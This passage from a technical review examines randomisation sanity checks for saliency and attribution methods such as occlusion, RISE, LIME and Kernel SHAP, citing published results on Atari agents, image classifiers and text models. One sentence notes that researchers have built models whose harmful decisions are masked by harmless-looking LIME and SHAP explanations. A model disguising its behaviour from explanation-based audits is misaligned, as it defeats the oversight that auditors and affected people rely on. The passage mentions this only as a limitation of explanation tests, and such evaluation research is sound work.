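| Pac-Man | advantage | black | SARFA, 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Breakout | q-value | noise | LIME, −0.48 ± 4.1 | −2.21 ± 2.9 |
| Breakout | advantage | noise | RISE, 0.85 ± 6.1 | −0.76 ± 5.8 |
| Breakout | q-value | black | LIME, 7.48 ± 9.6 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |
| Breakout | advantage | black | LIME, 0.71 ± 1.4 | 0.07 ± 0.2 |
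| Frostbite | q-value | noise | RISE, 0.92 ± 1.1 | 0.88 ± 1.1 |
| Frostbite | advantage | noise | Noise Sensitivity, 0.38 ± 1.2 | 0.40 ± 1.2 |
| Frostbite | q-value | black | Occlusion, 5.65 ± 3.1 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Frostbite | advantage | black | SARFA, 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| Space Invaders | q-value | noise | RISE, −0.39 ± 0.4 | −1.10 ± 0.8 |
| Space Invaders | advantage | noise | LIME, 0.87 ± 4.3 | 0.89 ± 4.2 |
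| Space Invaders | q-value | black | LIME, 1.11 ± 0.3 | 0.56 ± 0.1 |
| Space Invaders | advantage | black | SARFA, 0.59 ± 0.4 | 0.13 ± 0.2 |

No method did well on every variant. With black replacement, the best method clearly beat the random maps in all four games. With noise, random maps had the highest mean for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, but only by 0.02 in each game. The standard errors of the random maps' means would be about 0.04 and 0.13 even if all 1,000 states were independent, so these results are best read as ties. A tie with random maps is still a poor result for an explanation method. Random maps also had a higher mean for the q-value in Pac-Man than every method except RISE.

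Much of this depends on the colour of the patches. Occlusion had used black patches. When Huber and colleagues repeated the test with grey ones, its Pac-Man score for the q-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 on the noise variant and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 on the black variant, below the random maps' 0.53. In Frostbite, the scores went from 0.56 to 3.54 on noise and from 5.65 to 0.50 on black. Grey may suit the noise variant because uniform noise averages out to a medium grey. SARFA with blurred circles also did better on noise and worse on black in most cases. With these changes, both methods also scored higher than the random maps on the two variants where the random maps had been ahead.

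A high insertion score therefore partly shows that the explanation method and the test alter the image in a similar way. Huber and colleagues conclude that each method measures something narrower than which region mattered most. Pac-Man has a black background, so covering an object with black removes it. SARFA with black circles therefore shows which objects affected the choice of action, while occlusion with black patches shows which objects affected the agent's estimate of the situation. For example, the displayed game score helps to predict future rewards, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move. Most methods often highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did.

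The time limit also affected the ranking. Occlusion with single-pixel patches scored 6.76 on the combined scale used for tuning, but took about 11 seconds per map. The benchmark used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which scored 2.33 and took 2.8 seconds. Someone who can run more queries might therefore get a different ranking.

### Results that rest on pictures

Some other papers include a weight test as a brief check on a new method. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, propose h-Shap, a faster way to compute Shapley values for images. It divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 2⁴ = 16 queries. It drops every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold, divides the others into four again, and stops at a minimum size. With n smallest blocks, k of which are relevant, this takes at most

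16 × k × log₄(n)

queries. For 4,096 blocks and three relevant ones the limit is 288, whereas the full Shapley formula would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The saving is exact only if a single relevant block is enough to make the prediction positive, as when one infected cell makes a blood sample infected.

Teneggi and colleagues tested a small convolutional network that detects crosses among other coloured shapes in artificial images with over 99% accuracy. They randomised all of its weights at once and report that the maps from every method they compared degraded completely. Three of these methods, h-Shap, LIME and PartitionExplainer, use only outputs. PartitionExplainer repeatedly halves the image and computes a variant of Shapley values for groups of features. Their evidence is example pictures, with no similarity scores.

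h-Shap's maps are especially hard to judge by eye, because the final map gives every pixel it keeps the same score, however little the output changed. A test that randomises every layer at once could also easily have missed Noise Sensitivity's weakness, which showed up at the output layer.

D-RISE, from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), extends RISE to models that draw boxes around objects. A detector returns many candidate boxes for each masked image, so D-RISE uses the one most similar to the box being explained. The similarity is the product of the overlap between the boxes, the agreement between their class probabilities and, where the detector provides it, the confidence that the box contains an object. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by its similarity. The paper describes the maps after weight randomisation as "unintelligible"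 and concludes that the method relies on the trained model. It predates the Atari benchmark, but it covers only one method and doesn't measure how similar the maps are before and after randomisation.

As with RISE, a detector that hardly responds to the image would also produce an unintelligible map, made up of chance differences in how often the masks show each part of it. With the 5,000 masks used for most of the paper's pictures, these differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4%. Such a picture shows that the original pattern is gone, but not how strongly the random detector responded.

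*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) tests its method S-RISE, which explains why a model considers two photographs to show the same person or different people. The test replaces the model's weights with ones that a network of the same family had learned for other vision tasks, rather than with random numbers. This is an advantage because a network that has learned to process images is less likely to return a constant output. The paper calls the resulting maps nonsense and concludes that S-RISE "fully relies on the trained recognition model". The example pictures support only the weaker conclusion that the maps visibly depend on the weights.

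### Published results by method

The table separates results with similarity scores from those based on pictures or a description. "Changed" means the map no longer resembled the original.

| Method | Model | Weights replaced | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE, SARFA | Deep Q-networks, four Atari games | Layer by layer from the output | Changed | Scores, Huber and colleagues |
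| LIME, three segmentations | Same | Same | Changed on rank correlation and SSIM, similar on edge histograms | Scores, Huber and colleagues |
| Noise Sensitivity | Same | Same | Little change from the output layer | Scores, Huber and colleagues |
| Noise Sensitivity, chosen action only | Same | Same | Changed | Scores, Huber and colleagues |
| h-Shap, PartitionExplainer, LIME | Small image classifier, artificial images | All at once | Changed | Pictures, Teneggi and colleagues |
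| D-RISE | Object detector | Random weights | Changed | Description, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* |
| S-RISE | Face recognition network | Weights from other vision tasks | Changed | Pictures, *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* |

The table has similarity scores only for game-playing agents. For the image classifier, the object detector and the face recognition network, it contains only pictures or a description. It has no entry for Kernel SHAP, and none of the models works with text or tabular data.

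Results for methods with similar names can't replace the missing results for Kernel SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP's explanations change when the model's weights are randomized. But DeepLift SHAP estimates Shapley values by passing signals backwards through the network, which requires access to the model's internals, while Kernel SHAP only queries the model.

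Surveys can also understate how much evidence exists. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) tabulate published randomisation results but leave the entries for Kernel SHAP, LIME and RISE blank, although the Atari benchmark covers LIME and RISE. A blank doesn't prove that no test exists, because they say it makes no claim about a method and their literature search ended in April 2025.

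Huber and colleagues expect their findings to extend to agents without visual input when the type of perturbation doesn't matter, and they give the fault in Noise Sensitivity as an example. This is reasonable, since summing over all actions discards the same information whatever the input looks like. Kernel SHAP's behaviour on a loan model with 30 columns is harder to predict, because it also depends on the baseline values, the number of samples and how strongly the random model responds. A bank that relies on such explanations would have to run the test on its own model. A decision forest has no layers to randomise one by one, but the bank can shuffle the values stored at the ends of the branches, which keeps the structure of the trees and scrambles their predictions.

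## Testing with wrong labels

The label randomisation test retrains the model on shuffled labels instead of overwriting its weights. It works for a decision forest as well as for a layered network. It requires the training data and a way to train the model, but no access to the weights, so a customer who trains a model through a commercial service could run it.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test, along with the weight test, to check whether an explanation depends on the relationship between inputs and labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same, they contain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

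### Running the test

Adebayo and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes). Both datasets contain small greyscale pictures in ten classes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Shuffle the labels across the whole training set and leave the pictures as they are. Shuffling keeps the number of examples per class the same. With ten equally common classes, about 10% of the pictures get their correct label back by chance, and with two classes about half do.

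2. Train the same type of network on the shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. Since the labels no longer follow from the pictures, the network can only reach this figure by memorising them. A network that stops early returns roughly the class frequencies for every input, and its maps then show little except sampling noise.

3. Confirm that accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance, which is about 10% here. The convolutional network trained on true MNIST labels reached 99.2%.

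4. Explain the same test pictures with both networks and compare the maps, using the same similarity measures as in the weight test.

The two networks come from separate training runs, which can produce different maps even when the labels are the same. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) measures this variation by training several networks on overlapping parts of one correctly labelled dataset and comparing their maps of the same image. For the label test, one extra network trained on the true labels is enough of a control to make the result easier to interpret. If the two networks trained on true labels have a map similarity of 0.6, a similarity of 0.1 with the shuffled network shows that the labels affect the maps. If both similarities are 0.1, the test cannot separate the effect of the labels from the variation between training runs.

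### Results for gradient methods

Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the input. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, many attributions changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible because, as in the weight test, multiplying by the input keeps the digit's outline. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for genuine explanations.

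Later summaries differ on whether these two methods passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups them with the problematic methods because the digit remains visible. Sarpong and Commey list both as passing. The data support either conclusion, depending on whether one looks at the digit's outline or the signs.

The comparison included no output-only method.

### What a faithful map should show

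A network that has memorised shuffled labels still computes a definite function of its input, and a faithful map shows what that function depends on. For example, if every training picture had a serial number in one corner, a network could memorise the labels by reading the number, and a faithful map would clearly highlight that corner. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* is therefore wrong to say that a model trained on random labels should return explanations "without information". Fel and colleagues make the related point that a method can be highly faithful to a random predictor.

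The test therefore requires only that the map differ from the properly trained network's map. As in the weight test, an output-only method passes if the outputs change in a way that its summary preserves. The label test has an advantage over the weight test because a network that has memorised its training set has to respond strongly to differences between pictures, whereas a network with random weights may return almost the same output for every picture.

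*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects that networks can extract accurate knowledge even from random or corrupted labels, so their explanations shouldn't necessarily change much. A network trained on fully shuffled labels that scores at chance on new pictures has no useful knowledge of the classes, but it may still have learned to detect strokes and edges. Comparing the two networks' outputs on the same altered inputs shows how differently they behave, and therefore how much the maps ought to change.

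Some models can't memorise shuffled labels. The toy classifier has only eight possible inputs. If the training data contain many rows for each, shuffling gives all eight groups roughly the same mix of labels, so the best prediction is always the overall class frequency and every occlusion score is close to 0. Similarly, a logistic regression on 30 columns can fit arbitrary labels perfectly for only about 60 records. For such models, the test compares a working classifier with a nearly constant one, which a method can pass easily.

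### Explaining the predicted class or the true class

The two networks disagree about most test pictures, so the tester has to decide which class to explain. Consider a classifier that distinguishes zeros from sevens, and a picture of a zero made up of three patches. The properly trained network is the toy classifier from before, with "zero" as the class of interest, and it gives "zero" a probability of 0.982. Suppose the network trained on shuffled labels predicts "seven", and its logit for that class is

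z = −1 + 3x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃

With all three patches visible, it also gives its answer a probability of 0.982. The table shows the occlusion scores.

| Network and class explained | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Signed rank correlation with first row | Absolute rank correlation with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, "zero" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – |
| Shuffled labels, "seven" (its prediction) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
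| Shuffled labels, "zero" (the true class) | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −1 | 1 |

Occlusion appears to fail if the tester explains each network's own prediction, because the maps agree, but it appears to pass if the tester explains "zero" both times, because the signed correlation is −1. With two classes, the shuffled network is right about half the time. If it uses the patches in this way on every picture, explaining the true class gives a correlation of 1 on half the pictures and −1 on the other half, which averages 0, while explaining the predictions gives 1 on all of them.

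Fel and colleagues hold that contradictory predictions should have different explanations, since one explanation can't account for two outcomes. By this principle, the first two rows shouldn't agree, yet both are accurate, because x₁ is the patch that pushes each network most strongly towards its answer. Fel and colleagues themselves observe that two decisions can depend on the same pixel locations but use different visual features there. A saliency map shows only the locations, so it can be the same for both decisions.

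Explaining the true class for both networks is the better main comparison, because both maps then explain the same class and the networks' disagreement appears as a difference in sign. This works less well when there are many classes. If "seven" has a probability of 0.982 and nine other classes share the rest equally, "zero" has 0.002. Removing x₁ raises this to 0.030, so the patch scores −0.03 instead of −0.25, and sampling noise can more easily hide it. Scoring the logit reduces this problem. Noise Sensitivity discards the sign, so it would give the two networks very similar maps whichever class the tester chose.

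### When only some labels are wrong

Real datasets often contain some wrong labels, but their labels are rarely fully shuffled. According to *Unifying VXAI*, testers can randomise all the labels or only a subset, and a good method should produce dissimilar maps. It is reasonable to expect this after a full shuffle, but not when only a small subset is randomised.

Suppose there are two classes and a fraction q of the labels is flipped at random. A model that learns the resulting label frequencies, without memorising individual examples, turns each probability p into

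p′ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p

When a fraction q of the labels is wrong, occlusion, LIME and Shapley scores all shrink by the factor 1 − 2q. With 10% wrong labels, the toy classifier's occlusion scores fall from 0.25, 0.10 and 0 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0. Their order stays the same, and so does the map after scaling. At q = 0.5, equivalent to a full shuffle of two equally common classes, the scores are 0. At q = 1, they are the original scores with the opposite sign. A map from a model trained on 10% wrong labels looks normal because the model has learned nearly the right thing.

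Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran this experiment with LIME, Kernel SHAP and more than a dozen methods that use a model's internals. They trained a convolutional network on 8,600 pictures to distinguish birds from dogs and flipped 10% of the training labels. Test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for the network trained on correct labels. For individual training pictures, they compared the maps from a model trained with the picture's correct label and a model trained with the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. They concluded that such maps might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples.

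The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find wrong labels this way, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%. That accuracy could not have exceeded 90% if the network had ignored every wrong label, so it must have memorised at least about a third of them. It may have classified up to two thirds of the mislabelled pictures correctly despite their labels, and a faithful map should hardly change for those pictures.

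Another experiment in the same study shows that SSIM is also a weak measure of agreement here. Adebayo and colleagues generated explanations for Fashion MNIST pictures using a model trained on them and models trained for different tasks. The table gives the average similarity over 190 pictures.

| The other model's training data | LIME, SSIM | LIME, rank correlation | Kernel SHAP, SSIM | Kernel SHAP, rank correlation |
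|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.38 | −0.045 |

Models trained on clothes and models trained on birds and dogs have almost nothing in common, yet their maps reach an SSIM of 0.72, close to the lowest value in the mislabelling experiment. The rank correlations are near zero, apart from a weak 0.18 for LIME. The two experiments used different kinds of pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but two maps can have an SSIM in the low 0.7s without ranking the same parts of a picture highest. The low rank correlations are also encouraging for both output-only methods, because they show that the rankings depend heavily on what the model was trained to do.

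### Other faults and the user study

The maps did reveal another data fault in the same study. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. When the researchers compared the maps with the map of the background alone, the SSIM was 0.88 for LIME and 0.78 for Kernel SHAP. A saliency map can show this fault because, unlike scattered wrong labels, it changes which part of the picture the model uses.

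Ranking the training examples by their influence looks more promising for finding individual wrong labels. In a small trial on 50 mislabelled pictures, a user would have needed to check 11% of the training set on average to find one. The method needs access to the model's internals, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that it requires much more testing.

The study also repeated the weight test on VGG-16, starting at the output layer, with 200 ImageNet photographs. The maps that hardly changed came from methods that modify the backward pass through the network, such as Guided Backpropagation. LIME and Kernel SHAP were not among these methods, and the study groups both with those that did better in the randomisation tests. The weight-test evidence therefore now covers Kernel SHAP, and for LIME it now includes a large image classifier. The study reports the two methods' scores only as curves,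 so it is hard to say how much their maps changed.

A user study tested whether 54 people could recognise a defective model. They played quality testers at a company selling a classifier for ten dog breeds. They saw pictures with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. The maps came from three gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. One of the models was trained on fully shuffled labels, a much more serious fault than the 10% of flipped labels.

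Participants rejected the shuffled-label model, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, compared with 3 or 4 for the normal model. But most of them explained that they had relied on the predictions. Anyone who knows dogs can see that a model is wrong when it calls a pug a Saint Bernard. Participants were less certain about a model that had learned to recognise breeds by the backgrounds of the pictures, and its median ratings were 2 or 3 depending on the type of map. Its predictions on the pictures shown looked less suspicious, which left the maps as the main clue. The researchers point out that people might rely more on the maps in a field they don't know. A loan officer, for example, can't tell from an application alone that a predicted default is wrong.

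### LIME on house prices

LIME has also been tested with fully shuffled labels, but with a different criterion. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) explain an input several times with slightly different versions of a network and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each feature's score. They expect the standard deviation to be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels, because its explanations should be less certain.

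The study tested LIME on California Housing, a tabular dataset for predicting house prices, with four ways of producing different versions of the network. Dropout switches off random units, DropConnect sets random weights to zero, Flipout draws the weights from a learned distribution, and an ensemble consists of several separately trained networks.

| Versions of the network | LIME, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights |
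|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Passed | Failed |
| DropConnect | Failed | Failed |
| Flipout | Passed | Failed |
| Ensemble | Passed | Passed |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that Dropout and ensembles always pass, but their results for LIME with Dropout and random weights contradict this. The results in the table also vary with the uncertainty method, so each verdict applies to LIME combined with a particular method rather than to LIME alone.

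None of these results shows whether LIME's explanation changes with the labels. If a feature scores 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05 on true labels, and 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20 on shuffled ones, LIME passes even though its average explanation is the same. The network is also too small to memorise the shuffled prices. It has four layers with 8, 8, 8 and 1 units, or about 225 adjustable numbers, while the dataset has about 20,000 records. The network probably learned to predict something close to the average instead.

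### How much evidence there is

Most newer label tests come from papers that propose the method being tested. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) and *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) both follow the original procedure, including the 95% training accuracy, but their methods use the network's internals. Sarpong and Commey's table also has blanks for the label test.

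There is therefore little evidence on how output-only methods respond to wrong labels. The house-price experiment tested LIME, and the experiment with 10% wrong labels tested LIME and Kernel SHAP, but neither compared maps before and after a full shuffle of the labels. None of this work reports a label test for occlusion or RISE. The formula φ = A v gives good reason to expect their maps to change, but the choice of class and the method's summary can still hide the change.

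The missing experiment would take little compute for occlusion. Explaining an MNIST picture divided into 49 patches takes 50 queries, so explaining all 10,000 test pictures with both networks takes one million. An ordinary computer can run that many quickly on networks this small.

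## What passing or failing proves

If a method's maps stay the same when the model's weights are randomized, even though the model's outputs change, the method ignores something it should depend on. A pass shows only that the maps changed. A program that ignores the model and draws random maps passes, because its maps for the trained and randomized networks are unrelated. A program that computes correct occlusion scores but assigns them to the wrong patches also passes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

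Developers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which sends relevance scores backwards through the network. The modified versions use the gradients of all classes instead of one and set some scores to zero. They pass the tests, and the paper suggests that their maps may also be better, but passing doesn't establish that. Passing also doesn't protect against a dishonest model owner. Researchers have built models that make harmful decisions but have harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

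Many of the published objections are to a more ambitious use of the weight test, which treats a bigger change in the map as a sign of a better explanation.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues show why SSIM is unsuitable for ranking methods. Its formula has the covariance of the two maps in the numerator, so unrelated maps score close to zero. They prove that, for windows with fixed means and no negative covariance, unrelated maps give the lowest expected absolute SSIM, which is at most

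C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps scaled between −1 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0036. If both windows have a variance of 0.1, the limit is 0.018. A low similarity can therefore come from the new weights, noise in the explanation method, or both. Rank correlation has the same weakness, because unrelated maps have an average correlation of zero.

Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a removal test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. In the weight test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the removal test, it and several versions of LRP did substantially better than all three. Binder and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to noise, since the gradients of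 deep networks vary almost randomly from pixel to pixel, which lowers their similarity scores.

The reversal is a good reason not to rank methods by the weight test, but it is weaker evidence that Guided Backpropagation explains the model well. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that outlined the object regardless of what the network had learned could still pick out patches that matter to the output. The results of removal tests also depend on what replaces the removed patches, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge and the Atari insertion scores confirmed.

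Their conclusion is compatible with the test's original purpose. They accept that an explanation should change when the model changes, and they recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether the explanation changes at all.

Among output-only methods, the objection applies only to those that sample. RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP usually do, and too few samples lower the similarity whatever the model's weights are, so a developer could improve such a method's result by running fewer queries. Occlusion and exact Shapley values have no sampling noise, and a second run on the same deterministic model gives identical scores.

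### When similar maps are correct

Randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the model's behaviour intact, so a correct explanation should stay partly the same. To illustrate this, Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG-16 after layer 12, using five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake. The activations at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern.

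Skip connections have a similar effect. Suppose that, near one input, the output is the sum of a part K, which travels along the skip connection, and a part R, which depends on the randomised weights. If the explanation method is linear in the outputs, then

φ(K + R) = φ(K) + φ(R)

and randomisation changes only φ(R). Every method of the form φ = A v is linear in this sense, so the argument applies to occlusion, RISE and Shapley values when they explain the logit. It holds only approximately for probabilities, because the softmax function is not linear.

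In the toy classifier, let the logit be K + R, where K is −1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and R is x₁ + x₂. If randomisation turns R into 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃, the occlusion scores on the logit change from 3, 2 and 0 to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, yet each set is exactly right for its own version of the classifier.

Binder and colleagues suggest either scoring only the features that the unchanged layers respond to or removing the unchanged component before comparing the maps. They admit that both remedies are hard to define formally or must be adapted to each architecture. Full randomisation is a simpler way to avoid the problem when testing an output-only method.

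### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two versions of the weight test that address these objections. In the first, Smooth MPRT, the tester makes copies of the input with random noise added, explains every copy with both networks, averages the maps for each network and compares the two averages. The tester randomises the layers starting from the input instead of the output, so that trained lower layers don't keep supplying the same signals. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies because the results changed sharply as the number of copies rose to 50 and only slightly beyond that.

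With 50 copies, the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose sharply, while those of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. This supports the claim that noise had made gradient methods look better. But the correction was modest, as the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps with each other. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy

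H = −(the sum over all bins of pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result of the test is

(H for the random network − H for the trained network) / H for the trained network

A positive value means the map became more complex. This version keeps the signs of the scores, needs no separate scaling and uses only two explanations per image. A generator of random maps should score about 0, because its maps are equally complex for both networks.

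Hedström and colleagues used Efficient MPRT to test ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best in all four, and Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which makes the ranking hard to use for choosing a method.

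They also measured the tests' reliability. A reliable test should give stable results after a slight disturbance of the input or the model, and different results after a severe one. In each of 16 comparisons, a new version beat the original, with Efficient MPRT coming first in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. But the scores ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many differences were smaller than their standard deviations.

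None of the ten methods was output-only, and Efficient MPRT suits such methods poorly because it can score a noisy map far better than a correct one. Suppose half of an occlusion map's scores fall into one bin and half into another, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If the random network returns the same output for every input, all its occlusion scores are correctly 0, so the entropy is 0 and the test result is −1, the worst possible. A RISE map of the same network consists of chance differences between masks. If these fill ten bins evenly, the entropy is 2.30, and with the same starting entropy of 0.69 the result is 2.3.

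Smooth MPRT does not have this fault, but it requires many queries. RISE needs 100,000 queries for one image with 1,000 masks per map, 50 noisy copies of the image and two networks. Averaging repeated runs on the original image reduces sampling noise just as well without changing the input.

The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree after randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that Guided Backpropagation failed. The verdicts differ because the studies require different amounts of change, and neither a similarity score nor an entropy score has a natural cut-off.

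### Other tasks and other kinds of data

Whether a method passes also depends on what the pictures contain. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, so its map can resemble the trained network's map even if the explanation method works well. They call this confounding because the task determines both the trained model and the test pictures.

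Their remedy is to average over several tasks t on which a picture x could occur:

Λ(x) = the sum over t of [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Researchers built tasks for which they knew the correct saliency map. In one, each digit could come with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The maps from plain gradients and from Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and differed visibly from the maps for a random network.

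These examples show that Guided Backpropagation isn't always insensitive to the model, but they don't refute the original criticism. Λ(x) can differ from zero because of a single artificial task, even if the maps for ordinary digit recognition hardly change. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully designed test may be so easy that it can't distinguish between the available methods.

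The confounding affects output-only methods too, because putting a black patch on the black background around a digit changes nothing, whether the network is trained or random. Pictures with two objects make a better test, because the trained and random networks can then depend on different objects.

Results also differ between images and text. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* compared integrated gradients on the Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model adapted to judge the sentiment of sentences. The method usually multiplies the gradients by the input's distance from the baseline. On images, this multiplication roughly doubled the SSIM under randomisation. On text, the maps lost their resemblance to the originals both with and without the multiplication, with a median similarity close to zero over ten randomisations of each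 layer. The paper attributes this to each word's score being the sum of many positive and negative values, which cancel the effect of the multiplication.

The contrast between images and text is partly due to the choice of measure, since the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The image maps' rank correlation with the originals also fell to about zero once the output layer was randomized. The study tested no output-only method, so it doesn't show how LIME or Kernel SHAP behaves on text, but it does show that a result on images can't replace a test on text. Such a test needs many sentences, because the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has a standard deviation of 0.45 for a six-word sentence, compared with 0.14 for 49 image patches.

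### Random networks that keep real structure

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* points out that when an explanation does badly in a test, the cause may be the explanation method or the model. The paper argues that this problem affects the randomisation tests and every other kind of evaluation except comparison with models simple enough that the correct scores are known, and that even this exception has limits.

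In one example, LIME gives high scores to the bird's body in a photograph of an indigo bunting. If a tester removes the body and the classifier still predicts "bird", LIME fails the removal test, although the classifier may be wrong about the altered picture. This objection to the test is convincing if the explanation is meant to show what identifies a bird, but less so if it is meant to describe the classifier, because the classifier's mistakes are then part of what needs explaining.

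Similarly, in the weight test, a random network may still process its input in an orderly way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found evidence of this in Pythia, a family of language models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals down into features that people may be able to interpret. They then had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted which words activate it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When they fed the trained model random noise instead of word representations, the score fell almost to chance.

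One possible reason is that random weights preserve patterns already present in language, in which case the descriptions of the random network may be accurate. The networks did differ on a separate measure. Features in later layers depended less on single words in the trained model but remained simple in the random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores alone do not prove learned computation, and call for routine comparisons with random networks.

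When a sanity check fails, the cause is easier to find for an output-only method, because a tester can examine the recorded outputs and the fixed calculation separately. With Noise Sensitivity, the calculation was at fault.

### Random networks as a statistical null

Recent work uses random networks to decide whether a finding about a trained network is remarkable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found meaningful activity in a dead fish. The paper proposes a hypothesis test. The analyst calculates a statistic T for the trained network and for B randomised copies, and then

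p = (1 + the number of random networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal signals. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, and the random layers passed it on.

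For attributions, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. This choice doesn't work for occlusion. Its scores are the effects of removing single features, so they describe random networks as accurately as the trained one. The correlation is 1 for every network, so p is always 1.

A more useful test for output-only methods is to check a claim about the model against random networks. Suppose an analyst claims that a chest X-ray classifier has learned to use the area around a tumour, because that area receives 40% of the total absolute attribution. If none of 20 random networks reaches 40%, the p-value is 0.048. If half of them do, perhaps because the tumour is bright and the rest of the image is dark, the attribution map is no evidence that the model learned to use that area, although the map may still be faithful to the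 model.

Random networks can also serve as a control for similarity scores, because even unrelated networks can produce similar maps if they share an architecture and an input. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to explain a weather-forecasting network and five randomised copies. It compared the trained network's maps with the random networks' maps, and the random networks' maps with one another. For forecasts of Hurricane Laura, maps from two random networks were always more alike than maps from the trained network and a random one. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors. The shared architecture and input therefore don't fully explain the trained network's maps.

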